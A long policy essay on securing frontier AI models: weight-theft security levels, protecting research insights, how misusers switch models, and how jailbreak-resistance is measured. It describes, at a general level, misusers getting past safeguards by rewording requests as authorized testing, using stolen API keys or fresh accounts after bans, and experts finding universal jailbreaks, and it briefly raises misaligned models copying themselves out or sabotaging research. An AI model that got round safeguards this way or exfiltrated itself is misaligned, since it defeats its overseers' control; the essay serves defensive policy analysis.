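The draft puts research and training on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", and only machines in an enclave can use the protected weights directly. These machines run only code that the company has tested and signed. Each enclave sits in a single building, and a physical limit on outgoing data is supposed to prevent theft even if every other defence fails. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days. Larger legitimate transfers have to travel on encrypted disks, so training one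 model across several sites may become impractical.

The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals, double interlocking doors and usually no windows. Two authorized people must be present at all times. Staff pass through five grades of vetting, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as the closest a private company can get to government clearance, though they aren't sure it is good enough.

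SL5 also requires AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the surrounding computer or physically attacks the chip. But Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for some of this protection, and commercial designs generally don't try to resist physical attack. The draft requires all outside data to be screened, because poisoned training data could sabotage a model, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet screen reliably against a sophisticated attacker. They are also unsure whether any long-distance connection between enclaves can be made safe from a state.

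All this is easier to accept for a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which is the main case the task force has in mind. A company that sells the same model over the internet can't put every copy behind an air gap. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes special buildings for running finished models, with one-way data links. Even this design has drawbacks, including limited connectivity and fixed software.

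The timetable looks tight. In May 2025 a leader of the task force, which then had about 40 people, said in *Security* (2025) that it wanted to make SL5 possible within three years, so the target has hardly moved. But *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk, suggests that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development. OpenAI has said it expects automated researchers, the models the task force most wants to protect, by 2028. If both estimates hold, those models could exist before SL5 security is ready.

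### Secrets that fit in a sentence

A thief who can't copy a model's weights may still learn how to build a similar model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved, about every eight months, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a secret that halves the required computing power again is worth roughly eight months of ordinary progress to a rival with the computers to use the secret.

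A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a terabyte for days does not stop someone from explaining an insight in conversation. Many employees also need to know these insights to do their jobs. With the help of 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 kinds of attack, six of them specific to insights. The experts worried most about people. They thought even OC1 attackers could exploit some gaps, such as exposed passwords and former employees, because doing so takes little skill and depends on the defender's mistakes.

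The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same five classes of attacker and rely mostly on dividing up knowledge. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive research only with people who need it. ISL3 makes the divisions formal and enforces them by computer. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so even a spy on the staff can reach only one. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments, remote work on the secrets stops, and the company may have to provide housing on site.

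These rules would hurt research more than tightly securing the weights would, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. Experts from intelligence backgrounds mostly considered measures such as shielded rooms essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Nobody has shown that a leading AI company could meet ISL5 without losing its leading position.

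A developer can reasonably choose different security levels for weights and insights, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. Someone assessing the developer should therefore ask for both levels, because a thief who is prevented from stealing and running the model may still be able to use stolen insights to build a similar one later.

### Where developers stand

Anthropic has been unusually specific about which attackers it can't stop. Its February 2026 Risk Report describes its ASL-3 standard as protecting weights against most attackers, with three exceptions: state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, and sophisticated insiders, in the broad sense the company adopted in May 2025.

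Elsewhere the same document describes the protections differently, as covering only non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. A state that attacks many companies at once with well-known methods isn't among the three exceptions, but it isn't a non-state attacker either, so a customer concerned about that case would have to ask whether the protections cover it.

Anthropic's stated scope also falls short of SL3. OC3 includes insiders with a lot of access, and RAND's example is a senior member of the research team. Many such people would count as sophisticated insiders under Anthropic's definition, which puts them outside its scope. A developer could therefore meet ASL-3 and still miss SL3.

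The company lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, a second person's approval for access, and a rule that only approved software may run on employees' devices. According to ai.rud.is, the company attached caveats to six of the ten in the August report, but did not disclose the caveats or say which six controls they applied to. It expects protecting the weights to get harder, because it keeps adding computers from providers whose security is uneven and thinks AI is improving faster than defences are.

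Outside estimates of AI companies' security are similar but rest on little public evidence. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies broadly at SL3, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most of them at SL2 or SL3. *After Mythos*, from the policy institute IAPS, considers most of them vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states, which would put them below SL3. The December 2026 reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Anthropic objected, reached similar conclusions.

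Other developers' security levels are harder to determine. In August 2025 xAI said that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without state backing, which is roughly a claim to SL3. Google DeepMind has published the RAND levels it recommends for models with particular dangerous abilities, but these recommendations don't show which level it has reached. The industry-wide estimates don't separate either company from Meta.

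| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's protections exclude state programmes that target it and sophisticated insiders | Disclosed by Anthropic |
| Anthropic has ten main controls on its weights | Disclosed, with six caveats withheld |
| xAI can stop motivated non-state attackers | Asserted by xAI in 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 | Estimated by outside reviewers |
| Most leading developers are at SL2 or SL3 | Estimated by outside observers |
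| How many people at cloud companies could reach machines that process the weights | Unknown to the public |
| Whether a skilled team hired to steal each developer's weights would succeed | Unknown to the public |

The last row matters most because a serious attempt at theft by hired experts shows whether a company's controls work, which a list of the controls it has bought cannot. SL3 already requires such tests, by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code. A developer that claims to meet SL3 should at least be able to show a regulator the results in private.

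### Whether Anthropic met its own standard

Anthropic promised under ASL-3 to protect its weights from corporate spies. A critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are cloud companies that also make AI models, and people there with access to the machines might be able to take the weights.

One possible defence is that such people are sophisticated insiders, whom the standard excludes. The critic thought this use of "insider" was too broad, because it would cover hundreds of people who don't work for Anthropic and whose employers have a motive to take the weights. A reader of the policy would be unlikely to guess that the standard excludes them.

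Someone replying from Anthropic's side doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorized access to the weights. The critic answered that authorization didn't matter, because Anthropic's definition was based on access to systems that process the weights. A technician may have that access without permission to touch the weights themselves.

The public evidence doesn't show that Anthropic broke its standard, but neither reading of the standard is very reassuring. If cloud staff are insiders, Anthropic may well have kept its promise, but the promise doesn't cover one of the most direct ways a rival could steal the weights. If they are outsiders, the promise covers them, but only Anthropic and its partners can tell whether protections such as encryption and monitoring are good enough to make physical access to a machine nearly useless to a thief.

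Anthropic has since made such disputes harder to settle. In February it wrote that it had dropped specific lists of required controls from its policy because they were too rigid, and it now describes ASL-3 by what the safeguards "aim to be". An outsider can check whether a company has a particular control much more easily than whether it is "highly protected", though a flexible standard may well produce better security, since the right controls change quickly.

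### Is it worth trying to keep states out?

People who favour "state-proof" security often mean something less absolute than the term suggests. In one version, a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. If each two-year period were independent, the chance of at least one theft in six years would be between 27% and 49%.

Pessimists can point out that American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft all invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. OC5 may not be the worst case, because its budget stops at $1 billion, less than a large AI data centre can cost. A government that considered a model vital to its survival could spend far more on stealing it. A company that was the only one to accept SL5's restrictions would probably lose ground to its competitors.

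However, model weights are in some ways easier to protect than the secrets spies usually steal. They are very large, and a company can keep them in a few places. Most people who use a model, often including researchers, need only its answers and not the file itself, whereas an intelligence analyst has to see a document to use it. At the hypothetical limit of one megabyte a second, stealing a memo would take less than a second, while stealing the model would take those 11 days. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and compatible with ordinary work and others calling them ineffective and very disruptive.

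The argument for security that can withstand state attackers is therefore stronger for a model that a company uses only internally than for one it runs for millions of customers in rented data centres. Even for an internal model, the argument applies only to protecting the weights, not the ideas behind them.

A developer that can't reach SL5 may still gain a lot from SL4. Suppose that an OC4 operation costing $10 million has a 50% chance against a developer at SL3. The theft pays if the weights are worth more than $20 million to the attacker. If the developer moves up to SL4 and the attacker now needs a $1 billion OC5 operation for the same 50% chance, the weights have to be worth more than $2 billion. Few attackers could pay that, and a state that could would have to use up one of its handful of top-priority operations. (The real gap is smaller, because the budgets are upper limits and states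 reuse their tools.)

Relative security matters here too, because if only one of three leading developers reaches SL4, a state that would accept any of their models can steal one from either of the others for $10 million. Reducing the number of attackers who can steal a model protects the public only if all three developers do it. It also helps much less if a single theft would be catastrophic, since the remaining attackers are the most capable.

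Misaligned models, as well as states, are a reason to go beyond SL3. Thiergart and colleagues note that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research. A developer might therefore want much of SL4 or SL5 even if it thought the most capable states would get in anyway.

Better security could also encourage a race. Suppose that being first to build a model is worth 100 to a developer if it keeps the model secure and 40 if a thief steals it. Being first is then worth 70 on average when the chance of theft is 50%, and 94 when the chance is 10%, so better security gives the developer more reason to hurry. A rival state that can no longer steal the model may spend more on its own models or try to sabotage the leader's.

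But poor security can also encourage haste. A developer six months ahead of its rivals could spend part of that time on safety tests if it were confident the weights wouldn't be stolen. If it expected a thief to be running the model without safeguards next month, waiting would look pointless. Nobody has measured either effect, and which is stronger probably depends more on what the leader wants to do with its lead than on how well it guards the weights.

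The security measures slow research down, which gives each company a reason to wait for the others to adopt them first. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, and the draft standard also expects that companies may need government help to vet staff. If every American developer had to meet the same level, none would fall behind the others by complying. They could still fall behind Chinese developers, whom an American rule wouldn't bind, although those developers would also find it harder to catch up by stealing weights.

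## When misusers can turn to another model

Only a few companies hold model weights that a state would use one of its best operations to steal. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime has far more options. If one developer's safeguards stop him, he can try another developer, buy stolen access, or download an open-weight model. The harm a developer does by failing to stop him therefore depends partly on what help he could have got elsewhere.

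### What a model adds

In the early arguments over whether companies should publish model weights, critics often showed that an open-weight model would answer a dangerous question. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues objected in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that this proves little if the same person could have got the same answer from a search engine or a closed model. They wanted the debate to be about marginal risk, meaning the risk that the model itself adds. They argued that anyone warning of a danger should first describe the threat, and the risk and defences that exist without open models. The person should then give evidence of the added risk, say how hard it would be to defend against, and state the assumptions behind the analysis. Most of the misuse studies they checked had skipped some of these steps, so the research couldn't show how much risk open models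 added.

The test doesn't always favour open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Developers of closed models can use the same argument. If a free model would have helped a criminal nearly as much, a closed model that helps him does little extra harm.

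Suppose 1,000 people want to commit the same crime with a model's help. With the best open-weight model, 2% of them would succeed. With a stronger closed model, 10% would, but its safeguards fail for only one misuser in five, and the rest use the open model instead. Of the 200 who get the closed model's help, 20 succeed, and of the other 800, 16 do, for a total of 36, or 3.6%. Without the closed model, 20 would have succeeded, so it raises the success rate by 1.6 percentage points.

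Now suppose the open model improves until 9% of its users succeed, while the closed model and its safeguards stay the same. There are 20 + 72 = 92 successes, or 9.2%. Without the closed model there would be 90, so the closed model adds only 0.2 percentage points. Its marginal risk has fallen by seven-eighths, but the absolute risk, meaning the overall chance of success, is about two and a half times what it was.

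In general, the closed model adds

f × (c − o)

where f is the share of misusers whom its safeguards fail to stop, c is their chance of success with the closed model, and o is their chance with the best alternative. The developer controls f and, by training stronger models, c. Other people control o.

| Success with open model | Closed model's safeguards fail for | Overall success | Closed model adds |
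|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 5 | 3.6% | 1.6 points |
| 2% | 1 in 20 | 2.4% | 0.4 points |
| 9% | 1 in 5 | 9.2% | 0.2 points |
| 9% | 1 in 20 | 9.05% | 0.05 points |

Better safeguards prevent 12 crimes per 1,000 attempts when the open model is weak, but only one or two when it is nearly as good as the closed one. Strict safeguards also block some requests from honest customers, so the case for them is weaker when a developer's model is barely better than the open ones.

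But even a small addition can matter if each success could do great harm. Two extra successes per 1,000 attempts might not matter much for card fraud, but they would for a crime that could kill thousands of people.

The calculation also assumes that misusers are all alike, which can hide how much the closed model helps those who get past its safeguards. The one in five who do are probably more skilled or more patient than the others, and they may get more out of a strong model. If that group would succeed 30% of the time with the closed model and 15% with the open one, the closed model adds 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points.

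### When it helps to have better safeguards than peers

Suppose developers A and B have equally good closed models, each of which gives a misuser a 10% chance of success, and the open model gives 2%. A's safeguards fail for one misuser in five and B's for one in two. If every misuser tries both and the failures are independent, 60% get help from at least one of them, the rest use the open model, and 6.8% succeed overall. Without A, 6% would succeed, so A adds 0.8 percentage points. If A's safeguards were only as good as B's, A would add 2 percentage points.

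A's lead over B therefore reduces A's own contribution, but it doesn't make the public very safe, because B still helps many of the people A turns away. Even if A stopped every misuser, 6% would still succeed.

If B's model were instead only as useful as the open one, B could drop its safeguards without adding to the risk. A would still add 1.6 points, which is all of the added risk, even though its safeguards are far better than B's. When only one developer's model has a given capability, comparing its safeguards with those of its peers tells us little. The judge has to decide whether a failure rate of one in five is acceptable for a model as capable as A's, which is a question about absolute security.

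A model can have close substitutes for some tasks but not for others. According to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, an independent evaluation compared Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with the closed models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but not as good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A developer could therefore reasonably cite Kimi as an alternative for the structured tasks, but not for finding and exploiting flaws.

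### Which models misusers choose

Software that works with many models gives the best evidence of what attackers prefer. ARTEX, released in July 2026, directs AI agents in attempts to break into computer systems. Its developer said he meant it for authorized testing, but criminals soon adopted it. It works with Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that copies controlled by attackers most often use Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash models. The report attributes these models' popularity to their balance of capability and low cost, and their lack of visible guardrails when users present their work as security testing.

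By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Attackers who leave their panels exposed may be more careless than others, and careful attackers could prefer different models. Still, attackers who could have chosen a leading American model mostly chose a cheaper model.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to a similar view in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency put the low cost of these attacks down to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to other companies' models without permission. Their customers could have used an open model, so some misusers evidently still think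 a closed one is worth paying for.

None of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new, which helps to explain why they don't need the best model. Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike said of the open models his company sees attackers using, "These are older models, the safeguards are easy to overcome." Loui also described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions, and the AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

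State hackers use open models too. In November 2025, Google's threat researchers described malware that sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba. Russian military hackers had used the malware against Ukraine. They could presumably have gotten access to a better model, but a small, free one was enough.

Plenty of misusers stay with closed models, however. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each by how concerning its use of AI was. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the rise, but serious attackers hadn't all left for models with weaker safeguards.

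Misusers may have stayed with safeguarded models partly because the safeguards didn't hinder them much. Uren describes a hacker in Ethiopia who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, telling the models it was authorized testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted after rewording the request. Uren thinks the hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. That may be right, but he had little reason to switch when he could get past every objection.

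Misusers also combine models. OpenAI's October 2025 report on misuse described groups that used ChatGPT alongside other companies' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a man producing fake news in Bangladesh who had Claude write at least 1,500 descriptions of pictures. Claude can't make pictures, so he probably gave the descriptions to another company's model. If a job needs two models, blocking the misuser from either one may stop it. In that case, f × (c − o) understates what each developer's safeguards can do.

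At least one group of attackers wanted a particular developer's model. A Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated aim was access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic says every attempt failed. The group didn't mind which supplier it went through, but it was targeting a specific model, so no open-weight model would have satisfied it.

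Each developer can report only the misuse it sees on its own service. Anthropic, for example, can count hackers who use Claude but not those who never tried it. The counts also don't show whose safeguards are better, because a developer that catches 80 of its 100 misusers will report more misuse than one that catches 50 of its 500. The FBI and the NCSC look at victims and attackers' own machines, so they can see misuse of any developer's model, but they learn only about attacks that somebody noticed.

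### What happens after a ban

Many people try to use a developer's models even after it has banned or blocked them. The man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic says it expects him to open more, and has set up automatic checks for his habits. Iranian propagandists, whose country Anthropic blocks, used foreign phone numbers and software that disguised their location.

Others use access that belongs to an honest customer. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. He tried to hack 42 organizations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters gang used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other victims. A stolen key also makes the misuser's traffic look like the victim's own. In criminologists' terms, these misusers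 changed their method but kept their target, the developer, so safeguards stricter than other developers' didn't divert them.

A misuser who switches models may not know which one he is now using. Anthropic found a group selling cheap access to Claude that secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their passwords. In early 2026 Google described an underground service that advertised its own custom AI for hacking but ran on commercial models, including Gemini. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, one such customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese army and submitted surveillance footage of a person he was tracking. If Anthropic is right,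 a person it had banned could have switched to Moonshot or DeepSeek and still received help from Claude.

No published study tracks how many banned users turn to another model and how many give up. The nearest evidence comes from police action against malware services. When police shut some of them down, criminals moved to a rival called Rhadamanthys, which gained customers until police took it down too in November 2025. Uren notes that those who moved still had to spend time and effort rebuilding their tools, and that brokers became warier about whom they sold to. Several of the closed services were running again within six months.

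Changing models is probably easier than changing malware. An ARTEX user can keep the same software and connect it to another model. But an amateur who uses a chatbot through its website may never have set up a model on their own computer, and might give up rather than switch.

If even a modest number of misusers give up when the closed model stops them, its marginal risk can be negative. Suppose 1,000 misusers try the closed model first, and its safeguards fail for one in five. Those who get through have a 10% chance of success, compared with 9% using the open model. If a tenth of the people the closed model stops abandon the crime and the rest switch to the open model, there are 20 successes with the closed model and 64.8 with the open one, or about 8.5% overall. Without the closed model, the rate would have been 9%. This holds only if those who gave up would otherwise have gone straight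 to the open model, and if being refused or banned is what put them off. Nobody knows whether as many as a tenth do give up.

A refusal can also make misuse less harmful without preventing it. A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and he switched to claims from anonymous sources. The safeguards partly succeeded, because he still got his propaganda but not the list that could have put those people in danger.

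A developer that bans misusers can no longer see what they do if they move to another model. Anthropic caught several influence campaigns before they had built an audience, because their operators were using Claude to prepare them. If the operators had run an open model on their own computers, Anthropic would not have seen this work. This is a reason to investigate and warn victims before banning an account, at least when waiting does no harm, but not a good reason to let the misuse continue.

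A ban also takes away only one of a group's tools. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned in October. The Russian operators also ran a front research centre in Latin America, and the Iranian operators had placed articles by seven invented journalists in about a dozen outlets. Both groups could presumably continue this work with another model or with human writers.

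### How far behind open-weight models are

In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed models that the public can use. Estimates of the gap go out of date quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 finding of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Casper and colleagues estimated 6 to 12 months in March 2026, but drew on work from 2024 and 2025. On structured cybersecurity tasks, Kimi 2.5 roughly matched Opus 4.5, released about two months before it, and GPT-5.2, released about six weeks before it. It was weaker at finding and exploiting flaws, so the gap there was longer.

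A model's marginal risk depends on how much more it helps with a particular misuse than the other models misusers can get. A general ranking can hide a large difference in the one ability a misuser needs. Models that developers keep to themselves don't count as alternatives unless someone steals them.

The gap also determines how long a closed model's extra risk lasts. Suppose 1,000 misusers try each month, and an open model takes six months to improve from 2% to 9%. If the improvement came all at once at the end, the closed model would add 16 successes a month until then, or 96 in all, and only two a month afterwards. Most of the benefit of its safeguards would also come in those first six months. Other people can use that time to repair the systems that the next open model will be able to attack.

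Open-weight models set a lasting minimum for what misusers can do, because nobody can recall them. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Users can also switch off any filter that comes with an open-weight model, and thousands of versions with their safeguards removed are already available.

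The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to act before release. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on October 23, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

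So Moonshot gave up 9.5 of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth. That is a sacrifice for a company whose customers want a model that is good with software. But anyone who downloaded the weights after their release on November 4 still got a model far better at hacking than the last one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka reported that by December 3 the model led the open-weight models in a ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Even after Moonshot's restraint, a closed developer that compares itself with the best free model can now point to a much more capable one.

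It isn't clear how well the removal of dangerous knowledge will hold. In some studies, filtering training data clearly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but one attempt with gpt-oss didn't work. Hacking is harder because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question. They also think that enough further training can undo any safeguard in an open model, so developers can only make undoing it more laborious.

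### Can every developer blame the others?

Marginal risk gives developers an obvious excuse. Suppose companies A and B have equally good models without safeguards, misusers are happy to use either, and 10% of them succeed. If either model disappeared, misusers would all use the other and 10% would still succeed, so each company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to the success rate. If both disappeared, misusers would turn to the open model and only 2% would succeed. The two models together therefore add 8 percentage points, and neither company accepts responsibility for them.

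The usual reply is that a company can't do much about this alone. If A starts blocking every misuser and they all move to B, 10% still succeed, and A has refused some honest customers for nothing. Uren argues more broadly that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for a world where everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. For routine hacking, the evidence from ARTEX and the NCSC mostly supports him.

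The reply's arithmetic is right if everyone A refuses turns to another model. But if half the misusers start with A and a quarter of those give up when it refuses them, overall success falls from 10% to 8.75%. That reduction is small, but it would be worth having if the crime were serious enough.

Once A stops all misusers, B can no longer argue that they would succeed with A's model anyway, and B's marginal risk rises from zero to 8 percentage points. The public is hardly safer at first, but a regulator now has to deal with only one company instead of two that each use the other as an excuse. If B then adopts the same safeguards, misusers' success rate falls to 2%. A's refusal may therefore reduce risk only slightly by itself and still be a necessary step towards a much larger reduction.

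Comparing each model only with its latest competitors also lets small increases in risk add up. If a rule allows any release that raises a misuser's chance of success by no more than one percentage point over the best alternative, eight releases could raise it from 2% to 10% without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the judge can also compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as the models and tools available in a given year.

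Some of the alternatives a developer cites may owe their abilities to that developer's own models. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training Qwen, at a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If an open model improves from 2% to 9% partly by learning from a closed one, the closed model's developer can't fairly attribute the whole improvement to others. The 0.2 points in the worked case would then be too low, because it leaves out what the closed model contributed through the open one.

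Developers may not all use the excuse that misusers can turn to another model. Moonshot took the cyberattack material out, though it could have pointed to other open models and left it in. But without a common standard, the least careful company determines what misusers can get. Özcan and colleagues noted that one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly.

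A developer that relies on marginal risk should at least have to name the alternative model and show that it helps just as much with the misuse in question. If the alternative is an open-weight model, testers should remove its safeguards first, since a determined misuser would. An open-weight model will still be available next year, but a competitor can repair its safeguards within days. A developer that had cited that competitor would then have the weaker safeguards and could no longer use the comparison to justify them.

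## Testing safeguards against a persistent misuser

Having better safeguards than its competitors doesn't help a developer against someone who needs its model in particular and keeps trying, like the criminal group that wanted an unreleased Claude model. Security then depends on how much work it takes to bypass the safeguards, how long a bypass keeps working, and how useful the resulting answers are.

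### Scores that only rank models

In the most common safeguard test, testers give several models the same harmful requests and count how many each one answers. Suppose model A answers 4%, B 15% and C 40%. This ranking is useful to a business choosing a chatbot for its customers. But the requests are fixed, so the test doesn't measure how well a model resists a persistent misuser, who looks at what failed and tries something else. The 4% also doesn't measure whether A's answers would have helped anyone do harm.

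Some developers compare a model only with its predecessor. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, reports the results of automated safety tests as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reader told only that the rate of bad answers fell by ten percentage points can't tell whether it fell from 60% to 50% or from 10% to zero.

| Measurement | What a judge learns from it | Standard |
|---|---|---|
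| Share of a fixed set of attacks that succeed | Which model resists those attacks better | Relative |
| Change since the previous model | Whether the developer is improving | Relative |
| Expert hours to find a universal jailbreak | What the first success costs a misuser | Absolute |
| Time until the developer repairs it | How long he can use it | Absolute |
| Quality of the answers that get through | What he gains | Absolute |
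| Share of traffic that the safeguards cover | Whether he meets them at all | Absolute |

The success rate in the first row is an absolute number, but it mostly reflects which attacks the testers chose. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on a Claude model, and adding classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and within a week four people had got past all eight of its levels. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who made a hundred attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

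### Hours of expert effort

Anthropic has measured the effort needed to break its safeguards partly through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report failures. For a prototype of its classifiers, it set ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got them all answered. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, records how long its own experts take to break a model's safeguards. It published two of these times in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. OpenAI has used AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI as testers, and describes their results in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

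| Safeguards | Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype classifiers, 2024 | 183 bounty participants | About 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's demonstration version, February 2025 | 339 members of the public | About 3,700 hours | Four people passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's newer classifiers, January 2026 | Outside and internal testers | About 1,700 hours | No universal jailbreak |
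| An unnamed model's biological safeguards | AISI | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| The same kind of safeguards on a model released six months later | AISI | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI's GPT-5, biological safeguards, August 2025 | FAR.AI | 80 hours | Nothing that beat every layer and still gave good answers |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, hacking safeguards, spring 2026 | AISI | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |

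AISI's two timings show that a model can rank first on security and still be weak in absolute terms. The later model took more than forty times as long to break as the earlier one, but an expert could still have broken it in a single day.

The bounty's hours aren't comparable with AISI's, although the bounty figures look far stronger. Three thousand hours spread over 183 people is about 16 hours each. One skilled person working full time would put in that many hours in two days and learn from every failure, so the bounty is little evidence of what that person could do in three months. The hours also measure only the effort of finding a jailbreak. If a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find and the finder shares it with 1,000 people, that is one hour of work per user.

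Government testers have advantages that a misuser lacks. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic describes giving testers from the two governments direct access to its classifiers' scores and, at critical times, talking to them daily. It found that sustained work of this kind uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did. A misuser without the scores would probably need longer than AISI's experts to find such weaknesses, but he has no deadline.

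"No universal jailbreak" means only that the testers didn't find one. After reading Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, thezvi concluded that AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels, and doubted that even AISI was close to the limit of what attackers could do. Anthropic has set a goal of making its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. Until it reaches that goal, finding no jailbreak in internal tests is weaker evidence than finding none in a bounty, and AISI may find jailbreaks that both have missed.

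Safeguards have still improved. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Anthropic's first result without a universal jailbreak came in January 2026. (The prototype had also withstood testing, but it refused too many harmless questions to be usable.) CNAS attributes the progress partly to developers adding classifiers, so that a harmful request has to get past several systems instead of one.

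A developer can always make jailbreaks harder to find by blocking more, so anyone judging its safeguards also needs to know how much they hinder honest users. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so it blocks some harmless prompts when the classifiers can't clearly identify them as safe. It also blocks many actions routine in professional security testing, until Anthropic has better ways to limit them to trusted users.

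### What counts as a failure

FAR.AI found a possible way past OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5, but the answers that came through were much worse. A test that counted only whether the model answered would have scored this as a complete failure of the safeguards, even though a misuser would have gained little from the answers. Similarly, when Anthropic examines real misuse, it estimates how much AI added to the attacker's speed, scale and depth.

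Developers and their critics disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. When a researcher published what he presented as a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it wasn't one. He had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all language models. In Anthropic's view, a true jailbreak has to get past the separate classifiers and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

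That definition seems right for an absolute standard, because it concerns what the misuser gains. But a company that applies it only after an embarrassing report can use it to rule that most failures don't count. Anthropic has since published a scale for rating jailbreaks, which should help if outsiders can apply it and reach the same rating.

A judge also has to check that the tested version is the one customers use. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI broke them, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying that the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and AISI has no equivalent figure for the final version.

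### After the first success

Developers don't expect their safeguards to hold every time. They argue that a dangerous project needs weeks of help, which gives them time to notice the misuse, ban the account and fix the weakness.

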